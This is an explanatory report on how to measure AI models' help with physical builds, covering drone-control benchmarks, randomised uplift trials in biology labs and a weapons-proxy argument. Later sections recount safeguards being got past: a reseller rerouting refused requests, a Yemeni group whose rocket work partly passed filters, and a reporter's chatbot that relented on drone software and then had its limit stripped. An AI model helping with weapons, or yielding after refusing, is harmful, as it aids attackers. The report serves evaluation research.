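*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, compares simulation with real flight in a different kind of test, where the model itself picks each of the drone's actions from a set of four. The team tested ten models, then gave a small one with 2 billion parameters extra training on examples of drone control. Its success rate in simulation rose from zero to only 31%, but it beat the leading general-purpose models in real flight. A tester who looked only at the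 famous models, or only at the simulated score, could easily have dismissed it.

For fabrication, a sensible compromise is to simulate many attempts and build a random sample of the designs that pass. Suppose 80 of 100 designs pass in simulation, and six of the ten that the team builds work. The estimate for the whole process is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, if designs that fail in simulation would also fail in reality. The sample has to be random because the estimate will be too high if the team builds the ten most promising designs.

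### Who publishes, and who runs the test

The bias towards publishing successes can be large. Suppose 20 hobbyists each ask a model for a circuit board, and each has a 10% chance of getting one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and those who succeed are the most likely to post about it. Readers will then see a working board but not the 18 or 19 failures. Adaptyv Bio's count is more informative because it includes the designs that didn't work.

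Companies that test their own products have a similar problem, since they choose the task, decide when to stop and can choose not to publish a poor result. Outside testers often have interests too. The developers of Atopile, a system for designing circuit boards as code, run EEBench. They designed Atopile with AI agents in mind, so they stand to gain if engineers think agents are useful. In their blog post, they nevertheless conclude that agents are a long way from replacing hardware engineers, and this conclusion deserves some extra weight because it runs against their interest.

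Drone-Bench is more independent than most tests of physical work. Andon Labs ran it, and Anthropic has had no access to the benchmark, which makes it hard to train a model on the tasks. But the two companies are close. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an earlier partnership in which Andon Labs set up a vending machine run by Claude at Anthropic's headquarters. World Journal reports that some critics also doubt the drone project is really about safety. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company tests dangerous uses so the public and policymakers can make informed decisions, and that it has no contracts with the US defence department. A repeat of the test by a group with no ties to Andon Labs or the developers would be more informative than a debate about motives.

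### How a test can underestimate a model

A poor setup can hide what a model can do. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task, and 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. With that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

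Designing a circuit board is also a long task in which later steps depend on earlier decisions, so a capable model could produce a poor design if its harness loses those decisions. Feedback also affects performance, as the FunCADBench results showed. A success shows that a model can do the task in at least one setup, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, a better tool or some extra training might reverse the result. Testers can make a failure stronger evidence by trying several setups, but they should report how many they tried, since the best of ten setups benefits from luck just as the best of ten runs does.

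### A minimum standard for reporting a build

A report of a physical build needs the five disclosures that any claim of end-to-end help requires. To show how often a model succeeds, it also needs:

- the level of success that the tester aimed for, with measurable requirements fixed before the first attempt;
- the number of attempts that anyone started, including abandoned ones, and the stage at which each one failed;
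- the model's exact version, its tools and the number of retries allowed at each stage;
- the number of human messages and edits of each kind, and the experience of the people who made them;
- the cost of the model, the parts and the fabrication, along with hours worked and days elapsed;
- the number of copies built from the same files, and separately the number of fresh starts from the same request;
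- who wrote the test, ran it and judged the results, and any financial ties to the model's developer.

For the greenhouse sensor, a hypothetical report could fit all this into a paragraph and a log file. It might state that two of six fresh attempts produced a sensor accurate to half a degree for a week, that three failed at layout and one at assembly, and that a beginner did the soldering and sent no diagnoses. The 95% interval for two successes in six attempts is about 4% to 78%. That range is very wide, but a reader would learn more from it than from a photograph of one of the two working sensors.

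## Measuring how much models help people build things

A model that produces two working greenhouse sensors in six attempts can do some of the work, but that result doesn't show how much the model would help a person. Some people could build the sensor with a search engine and a few video tutorials, while others would fail even with an excellent model because they couldn't describe what had gone wrong. To measure this help, called uplift, a tester needs to compare two groups of similar people, one with the model and one with only the resources they would otherwise have.

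The problem came up first in biology. According to the research organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a beginner could do more in a laboratory with such a model than without one.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it. Then

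absolute uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

relative uplift = *p*₁ / *p*₀.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The main outcome was whether participants finished a core sequence of three tasks, one of which was to keep a batch of cells growing.

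| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | about +14 points | 1.25 |

Uplift can therefore be negative, although the word suggests an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the term for this reason and notes that organisations define it differently. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it to mean help given to people who intend harm, while OpenAI has used it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next.

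Objects can rank differently by absolute and relative uplift. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% on a hard object and from 40% to 60% on an easy one. Relative uplift is higher for the hard object (3 against 1.5), but absolute uplift is higher for the easy one (20 points against 2). Estimating how many more people will succeed requires the absolute figure. The baseline also limits absolute uplift. If 80% of people can build the sensor from tutorials, a model can add at most 20 points.

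Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which is

[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

The odds ratio is close to the relative uplift when success is rare, but otherwise it is further from 1. For the cell-growing task, the odds ratio is about 1.8, although people with models were only 1.25 times as likely to succeed as people without them.

### Beginners, experts and models that work alone

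For a beginner, uplift usually means succeeding at something they would otherwise fail at. An expert would probably have succeeded anyway, so a tester would look for hours saved, fewer failed boards or more ambitious designs. The same model can help beginners and experts by very different amounts, because an expert will reject a wrong part suggested by the model that a beginner would solder in.

There is less evidence about experts. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomised study in which five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with or without an agent. The agent shortened the work and helped them recover when they got stuck. But all five also co-wrote the study, and the work was entirely on computers. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a member of Hong's team urges researchers to start piloting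 designs for expert uplift trials now, because studying many serious threats would require trials that are much harder to run than those with beginners.

A model can also replace the person, doing the job without anyone else contributing skill. Testers check for this by comparing the model working alone with a person using the model. If the model does better alone, the person's involvement is making the results worse.

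### Project Fetch

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers and engineers tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. None were robotics experts, though a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to Claude. Over one day in August 2025, the teams fetched the ball first with the manufacturer's controller and then with a control program they had written. Finally, they tried to make the robot fetch it by itself.

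The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. Online sources described several ways to do this, but some made false claims. The team without Claude believed one of these claims, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, which probably narrowed the gap between the teams.

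The team without Claude was faster at writing its control program and at tracking the robot's position, but its program showed only occasional still images, while the one written with Claude streamed live video. The team with Claude had almost solved the position-tracking task in about the same time, but its plot had flipped coordinates. It tried a completely different method, which failed, before fixing the plot. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects, such as a way to steer the robot with commands in everyday language.

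*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model that later helped the team, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

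| | Team without Claude (2025) | Team with Claude (2025) | Opus 4.7 alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Anthropic's claim of a 37.7-fold speed-up over the team without Claude is based on these four tasks. Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way to connect, and much of its code worked the first time, though it chose an outdated method for detecting the ball.

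Neither the team with Claude in 2025 nor Opus 4.7 in 2026 got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but lacked the control to get it there. People steering by hand could bring the ball back after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers did program the robot to fetch the ball autonomously, so expertise still made a difference on the hardest task.

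The 2025 experiment compared only two teams, which is too few to establish what Anthropic calls substantial uplift. Each team of four produced one result, so each group had a sample size of one. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have had an even chance of finishing first. With four teams in each group, the chance of all four Claude teams beating all the others by luck would be one in 70.

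The choice of participants may also have exaggerated the effect. They all used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said this felt strange. Their team expressed confusion about twice as often as the team with Claude. People who had never relied on a model would be less disoriented without one and would need time to learn to use one, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap between teams of such people. The time saved on connecting to the robot is still informative, because observers could see why it happened. The team with Claude tested several methods efficiently, while the other team followed bad advice from the web.

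### The largest trial of hands-on work

Hong and colleagues' trial has the strongest design so far for measuring help with physical work. It ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had to use harmless materials to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Staff gave them the goals and safety training but no instructions for the procedures or equipment.

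Several features make the comparison trustworthy. An independent statistician assigned people to groups. The team published its choice of main outcome before the work began, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The internet group worked on laptops that blocked AI tools. Four of its 76 members later reported occasionally using such tools, but excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

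The group with access to AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. It completed the core sequence slightly less often than the internet group, but the difference was only one person, so it isn't evidence that models made people worse at the task. The 95% confidence interval for the relative uplift is 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than double the success rate.

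The range is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the outcome. Their forecasts of 12% without models and 27% with them were also too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

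Measures of partial progress favored people with models, who were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. It estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 86% probability that it is above 1. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the team chose the method after seeing the results, though other versions of the analysis gave similar overall estimates.

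The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph to one. In a task that required choosing materials, participants with models sent their first request sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right things. The maker of the e-ink board also had trouble with wrong components, but could at least recognise them.

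Smaller laboratory studies are more favourable to the models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine three-day task. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 26% of the time. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show how well people would do unaided. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

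Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more confident conclusion from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose internal studies found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This shows that *p*₁ is above zero. The uplift also depends on how many of the same people would have succeeded with only the internet.

### Why a computer-based study found much more uplift

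Models helped beginners far more in a computer-based study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; not the FunCADBench team) gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology questions and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models, an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 3.4. The paper's headline result is that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio.

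Participants in both studies used models from roughly the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain the contrast with Hong's trial. Four other differences between the studies probably matter more.

The most important choice in measuring how much a model helps people is what counts as success. When the task is to answer a written question, the model can write the answer and the participant only has to submit it. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to models often included model-written text in their responses, and that those who deferred to the model more tended to score higher. In a laboratory task, the participant still has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

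The length of the task matters too. Zhang and colleagues scored questions and tasks separately, while Hong's main outcome required success at each of three tasks.

People with only internet access also did much better in the laboratory. More than half of Hong's internet group learned to grow cells without a model, whereas Zhang's internet group got only about one answer in 20 right. In one of Zhang's task sets, participants received the scientific paper containing the key method, and those without models did about as well as those with them (58% against 53%). Errors in running that part make the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding and explaining information.

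Finally, the studies differ in how well they were designed. Ten of Zhang's participants answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without models, while another 47 people did the coding tasks, usually one each. Assignment was only partly random, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but the gap is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

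Zhang and colleagues also compared people with models working alone, and the models often did better. On one set of molecular biology questions, beginners with models scored 25%, experts with the internet 33% and the best model alone 49%. The beginners had access to good answers but failed to get them from the models or to recognise them. People can still add something, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where people with models scored 28% and the best model alone 21%.

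Making a circuit board involves both design and manual work. A model can write the design files, so beginners might benefit at that stage as much as Zhang's participants did. Soldering and fault-finding are closer to the laboratory work in Hong's study, where a person has to turn advice into skilled movement and describe what they see. Uplift may therefore be large in design and much smaller at the workbench, a difference that an average over all stages wouldn't show, but nobody has tested this directly.

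### MIT's jet engines

MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a much more ambitious build. In spring 2026, seven teams totaling 31 undergraduates had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine, relying mainly on AI for engineering help. The challenge, called JARVIS, gave them essentially unlimited use of leading language models, as well as professional design software, machine shops and outside manufacturers. Many of the students had little experience with such engines, and some had never seen the inside of one.

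One team withdrew in the first week, and three became finalists. Two of the finalists ran full engine tests. Fast and Fractured, a team that had used AI heavily to compare designs, ignited its combustor on the first attempt, although no member had worked on a gas turbine before. Its engine test ended early when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winning team, 811 Crew, produced an engine that started and generated thrust.

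JARVIS had no comparison group, because every team had the same access to AI. The closest thing to a comparison is 811 Crew, which resisted using AI throughout and still won. But the team included mechanical engineers who knew how to build things and people who had studied gas turbines, so its win can't show that avoiding AI helped. Performance also correlated strongly with how many years the students had been at university. Zoltan Spakovszky, a professor who helped run the challenge, concludes that AI can substantially accelerate this sort of engineering, but this is his expert judgement of what he saw rather than a measurement of uplift.

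Students found the models good for summarising textbooks, learning software and listing design options, but the models' false statements and weak physics reasoning slowed them down once detailed design began. Manufacturing, rather than design, determined how fast the teams progressed. AI searches turned up manufacturers who had no interest in a student team's deadline, and the ones who delivered already knew someone on the team. The teams also drew on the expertise of professors, who prompted them with pointed questions, such as whether they had heard of a particular way of fitting parts together.

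### A fabrication trial that nobody has run

No published randomised trial seems to have compared people making a physical object with and without a model. The closest study is a classroom experiment reported in *Using ChatGPT with Novice Arduino Programmers* (Johnson, Doss and Estepp, 2024). It involved 33 students new to Arduino, a microcontroller board. Of these, 16 used ChatGPT 3.5 to write their programs and 17 wrote their own. The two groups' programs scored about the same, and the students without ChatGPT did better on a later test. The experiment dates from 2023, and the students produced programs rather than physical objects.

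Other studies cover parts of the question. Sagar (2024), in *Exploring the use of ChatGPT and the Prompting Framework*, ran a randomised trial with artists and designers learning to build circuits in a simulator. But the trial tested a method of writing prompts, and the people without the method did better. *WIP* (2026) follows one student who used a language model to find faults in real circuits, and outlines a controlled study in which several students will get circuits with planted faults. In *FabDreamer* (2026), all ten participants used an AI tool to design layered objects that survived laser cutting and assembly, but measuring uplift also requires the success rate without the tool.

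A trial with the greenhouse sensor would be feasible. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a task for measuring uplift should be safe, hard to complete without a model, representative of the work in question, divisible into segments, and objective to score. The sensor meets most of these criteria, but it may be too easy to build without a model, because shops sell kits and there are many tutorials online. The organisers could make it harder by ruling out ready-made microcontroller boards and requiring the circuit to fit an unusually shaped case.

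The participants would be adults who have never designed a circuit board or a CAD part. Each would work alone for six weeks, with two supervised four-hour sessions a week and enough money for two orders of boards. A random draw would put them in one of two arms:

- the internet, with all AI tools blocked;
- the internet plus one fixed version of a model, with software that lets it write and check design files.

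The main outcome would be whether the finished sensor, closed in its case, stays within half a degree of a reference thermometer and keeps sending readings for three days. The person running that test should not know who made which sensor. Staff would order exactly what each participant submitted and log any correction the manufacturer suggested. Participants who failed at board layout would be recorded as failing, but would then receive a working board so that the trial could also measure their soldering and fault-finding.

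The number of people needed depends on the expected success rates. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number in each arm is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

If 30% succeed without a model and 50% with one, the trial would need 91 people per arm, or about 100 to allow for uncertainty. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the figure to 154. If the sensor were as hard as Hong's core sequence, with success rates of 5% and 10%, the trial would need more than 430 people per arm.

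A pilot study would therefore have to come first, and it can't be tiny. If three of ten pilot participants succeed without a model, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in 40 would narrow the range to 17–47%, which is enough to tell whether the task needs to be harder or easier.

The main practical difficulty is keeping the groups separate. People in the internet-only group could consult a chatbot at home, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, warns that bonuses for success can tempt them to. Participants who know each other may also share what they learn. Holding supervised sessions in separate rooms and keeping the design files on the workshop's computers would each reduce both problems.

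The two arms would measure uplift for beginners. To test whether the model could replace the beginners, staff could also build about 30 sensors themselves, following the model's instructions literally and sending it only "continue" and the measurements it asked for. If these sensors worked as often as those built by beginners with the model, the beginners would have contributed little beyond manual work. Experienced engineers would need a separate trial that measured how many hours they took to build a working sensor, since most of them would succeed with or without the model.

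The cost would be moderate. Two attempts each for 200 people would cost $80,000 at Svensson's $200 per attempt, and paying each person $20 an hour for 48 hours would add $192,000. Staff and workshop space would be extra. According to GovAI's account of the biology trial, skilled people to run the operation are scarcer than money.

The model would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared. Hong's trial began in June 2025 and added two newer models partway through, and its results came out in February 2026. A later team could rerun the sensor task with a newer model, but it should also recruit a new internet arm, because tutorials improve and comparing volunteers from different years would lose the benefit of random assignment.

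## What tests on harmless objects show about dangerous ones

A trial with the greenhouse sensor could show how much a model helps beginners build a sensor. Evaluators who want to know whether the same model would help someone build a weapon need a further argument, and it works only if three things are true:

- the two objects need the same skills;
- the model will apply those skills for an attacker, despite its training to refuse and any filters around it;
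- skill is what the attacker lacks.

Each of these can be true for one attacker and false for another. A state arms programme may have plenty of materials but too few programmers, while a lone amateur may be short of both. The same sensor score can therefore matter a great deal for the state programme and very little for the amateur.

### How far engineering skill carries over

The case for transfer is that skills such as choosing parts and tracing faults are general, so they are as useful for an armed drone as for a crop-spraying one. Some direct evidence that a model's abilities carry over comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people have abused Claude. It says that a model trained on a leading model's answers, a process called distillation, could help with dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the answers contained little about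 either subject. But the report gives no figures, and the finding concerns knowledge and reasoning rather than making things. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to warn about distillation, because rivals have used it to copy Claude.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how alike two tasks are instead of assuming it. They would give each task 18 scores, covering such things as the expertise it takes, the amount of chemistry or programming involved, the materials it needs and how easily someone could detect it. One formula combines the scores of two tasks into a similarity *S*. Another turns *S* into the probability that the proxy is valid, meaning that uplift on the harmless task correlates well enough with uplift on the dangerous one:

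*P*(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁*S*)).

Vaccaro and colleagues give a worked example that pairs a harmless laboratory task with a dangerous planning task. The similarity is 0.78, and with β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59 the harmless task has an 88% chance of being a valid proxy. They assumed these values for illustration, and the values aren't very plausible. With the same β values, two tasks with nothing in common (*S* = 0) would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair. The example also uses a low threshold for validity, a correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task. Elsewhere in the paper, they require 25% of the variation.

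On a scale from 0 to 1, the two tasks in the example differ by at most 0.2 on skills, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four scores for risk. Most proxies will show the same pattern, because evaluators choose tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous one but are otherwise safe. However, some of the differences that make a proxy safe also make it easier, such as the fact that a person building a greenhouse sensor doesn't have to hide it.

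Evaluators can check whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on another, but checking whether it predicts uplift on a dangerous task would require measuring it there. Without that measurement, any estimate of uplift on dangerous tasks is an extrapolation from harmless ones.

### Anthropic's tests of simulated weapons software

The tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) make that last step much shorter. Working entirely in simulation, models wrote flight software for a small drone and improved it over a fixed number of flights. After each flight, they received the kind of data a human engineer would collect. The three tasks were steering the drone into a vehicle, releasing a weight over a target, and reaching a destination while interference blocked or falsified the satellite navigation.

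Four of the five models were versions of Claude. The other was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Share of simulated attempts that succeeded | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reaching a vehicle, average of all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
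| Releasing a weight within 5 metres of a still target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| The same with a moving target and gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

On the navigation task, Kimi K3 flew competently until the interference began, but ended up well over 100 metres from its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights. No model succeeded at the hardest setting.

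The gap between 80% and 70% in the top row could be chance. Each model had 60 launches in that setting, but they came from only five trials of 12 launches each. Within a trial, the model kept revising the same program, and launches of related programs tend to succeed or fail together. The gap between the leading Claude models and Kimi K3 is much larger and appears on all three tasks.

The models rank less consistently than the averages suggest. Sonnet 5 beat Kimi K3 when the target stood still but clearly lost to it when the target moved slowly. The same Anthropic post covers intelligence work, such as estimating where someone took a photograph, in which Mythos Preview did better than Opus 5. If the same models rank differently on two kinds of military work, a ranking based on circuit boards can't be a close guide to either.

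Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound because the models worked alone, without the internet or a person to read the flight data, and a motivated attacker would have both. This argument is convincing about the programs a person and a model could write together, but less so about whether those programs would fly, because the simulated scenery was far simpler than the real world and a program that copes with it may fail outdoors. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing in hardware. One of its defenses of the simulations is that they separate strong models from weak ones, but a test can do that without predicting how programs will perform outdoors.

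Anthropic says the tests also don't measure uplift directly, because they don't compare people working with a model to people working without one. It still concludes that models could give small groups expertise they used to lack, and that more groups will be able to develop precise weapons. It adds that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now, and calls for research into whether models can help attackers overcome it.

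### Whether the model will help

Designing a greenhouse sensor is harmless, so a test of that task measures what a model can do, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker. Such refusals may be a weak barrier. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models from several developers usually complied with simulated targeting tasks.

Safeguards still reduce the help some people get. Anthropic reports that its filters restricted the requests of a researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu to its weakest models, which it judges gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a service that resold access to Claude began sending requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. An attacker who does this will end up with the most capable model willing to help. The sensor score that matters for misuse is therefore that model's,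 which may be well below the best on the market.

Judging roughly from the drone tests, if filters kept an attacker from using any Claude model and left only Kimi K3 to help, the success rate at reaching a vehicle would fall from 20% to 1.6%. This large reduction would last only as long as open-weight models stay behind. Anthropic expects them to catch up and warns against mistaking the gap for safety. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the developers of such models and argues in the same post for protecting the democracies' lead in advanced chips.

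### Why more skill may change nothing

Suppose 100 people want to make some dangerous object, and a perfect model gives every one of them all the skill they need.

| What they lack at the start | People | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Skill only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Materials or equipment only | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Seventy people lack skill, but the model helps only the ten who lack nothing else, so successes rise from 5 to 15. If all seventy also lacked something else, a perfect model would not add any successes.

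Now suppose the same 100 people take part in a sensor trial with equally hard design work, where the organisers hand out parts and provide a workshop. Thirty would succeed without the model and all 100 with it. The absolute uplift is 70 percentage points on the sensor, compared with 10 on the dangerous object, because the organisers of the sensor trial have removed every constraint except skill.

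Relative uplift changes less, from 3.3 on the sensor to 3 on the dangerous object, because in this example people with and without skill are about equally likely to have the materials. In reality, someone with no engineering skill is probably less likely to have a workshop or a supplier. The relative uplift on the dangerous object would then be smaller too, and it would fall to 1, meaning no uplift, if everyone without skill also lacked materials.

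Some weapons can't be made without materials that are hard to get. An excellent design for a nuclear weapon is useless to someone without enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. Equipment can also be a constraint when a part needs a specialised machine whose makers check their customers.

A maker can usually test a harmless object more often than a weapon, a difference that is easy to overlook. If a sensor maker gets a working device on 30% of attempts and can make ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97%. Someone with the same skill who dares to test a weapon only twice has a 51% chance. A failed weapon test may injure the maker, destroy the only prototype or attract the police, and it may leave no evidence of what went wrong.

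A model also can't convey tacit knowledge in words. In the large laboratory trial in Massachusetts, beginners who used models completed the core sequence no more often than beginners who didn't, even though the laboratory provided everything they needed.

These constraints are much looser for some objects than for others. Shops sell many drone parts openly, and a commercial workshop will cut metal for anyone whose drawing looks ordinary. Someone who already owns a weapon may be able to improve it with software alone. Models can also help with buying. In one case Anthropic uncovered, a Russia-based procurement manager used Claude to look for suppliers and prepare paperwork to get goods around European trade controls. Each request, such as a price enquiry, looked ordinary on its own. More skill can therefore loosen the constraint on materials a little, an effect not included in the table of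 100 people.

### The misuse that Anthropic has found

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons, including that procurement case. Three of the groups or individuals were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four used Claude to develop weapons software or documents, and the other two used it for procurement and for gathering intelligence on a foreign weapons programme.

None of them was a beginner. The four that worked on weapons already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, and they used Claude to get through software and paperwork faster. One China-based user had Claude write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. These people lacked engineering time, which a model can supply in large amounts. A greenhouse sensor trial with beginners is therefore a poor proxy for this kind of help. Using engineers as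 the volunteers and counting the hours saved would make it a better one.

The group in Yemen went furthest. It used several copies of Claude at once in place of human software engineers, each with a separate job. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

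The cases establish that people with weapons programmes think a model is worth using, even when it takes some trouble to get access. They can't show how much the model helped, because Anthropic sees what people type but not what happens in their workshops, and it had only limited visibility of the Yemeni programme as a whole. In its report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean a judgement about speed, scale and depth, made without a comparison group. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so the absence of amateurs might mean that amateurs fail, that the filters stop them, or only that their attempts were less notable.

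### A beginner who tried to build an attack drone

*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the freelance reporter Matt Smith's months-long attempt to build an autonomous attack drone with advice from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Smith, who says his computer skills are rudimentary, wanted to show in a documentary that almost anyone could now build one. The drone was meant to drop chalk instead of an explosive.

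The chatbots raised concerns at first, but all four soon gave Smith shopping lists and instructions. One of them later refused to help with a central part of the software. After further conversation, it agreed to help with a restricted version, and Smith removed the restriction.

Smith had the drone's onboard computer recognising and following a moving object in a single day, but the physical work took months and went badly. The kit Smith first wanted was out of stock, and another never arrived after a month's wait, so the drone had to be assembled from dozens of separate parts. Wiring diagrams were wrong or didn't exist. The chatbots couldn't tell that one of about a dozen wires was in the wrong place, which a person looking at the drone might have spotted. Smith eventually hired drone experts in Africa and South Asia, and then a local expert to interpret what one of them said.

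The drone tipped over and damaged its propellers several times before Smith flew it by radio control and landed it gently. In late July it flew a stored route by itself. Its horizontal position was accurate, but it controlled its altitude poorly, and it hit the ground at high speed after returning to within a few feet of its starting point. The article describes no flight in which the drone followed a target or dropped anything.

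Smith concludes that current models can teach an unskilled person to plan such an attack but not to handle the physical work, and expects this to change within a few years. The contrast between a day of programming and months of assembly fits the other evidence that models help more with design than with physical construction. But programming with a model may not always be so quick. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes an airman, new to coding, who set out to write a battlefield application using chatbots. The airman spent most of the project learning to work around the chatbots' limitations and had to settle for a program that does basic document processing.

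Smith's attempt can't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far Smith would have got without the chatbots. Hobbyists were using free software and online tutorials to fly drones along stored routes long before chatbots existed, so the baseline for that part might be quite high. Smith also hired experts, which makes it harder to tell what the models contributed. Starting again without chatbots wouldn't settle the question, because Smith has already learned to solder and fly.

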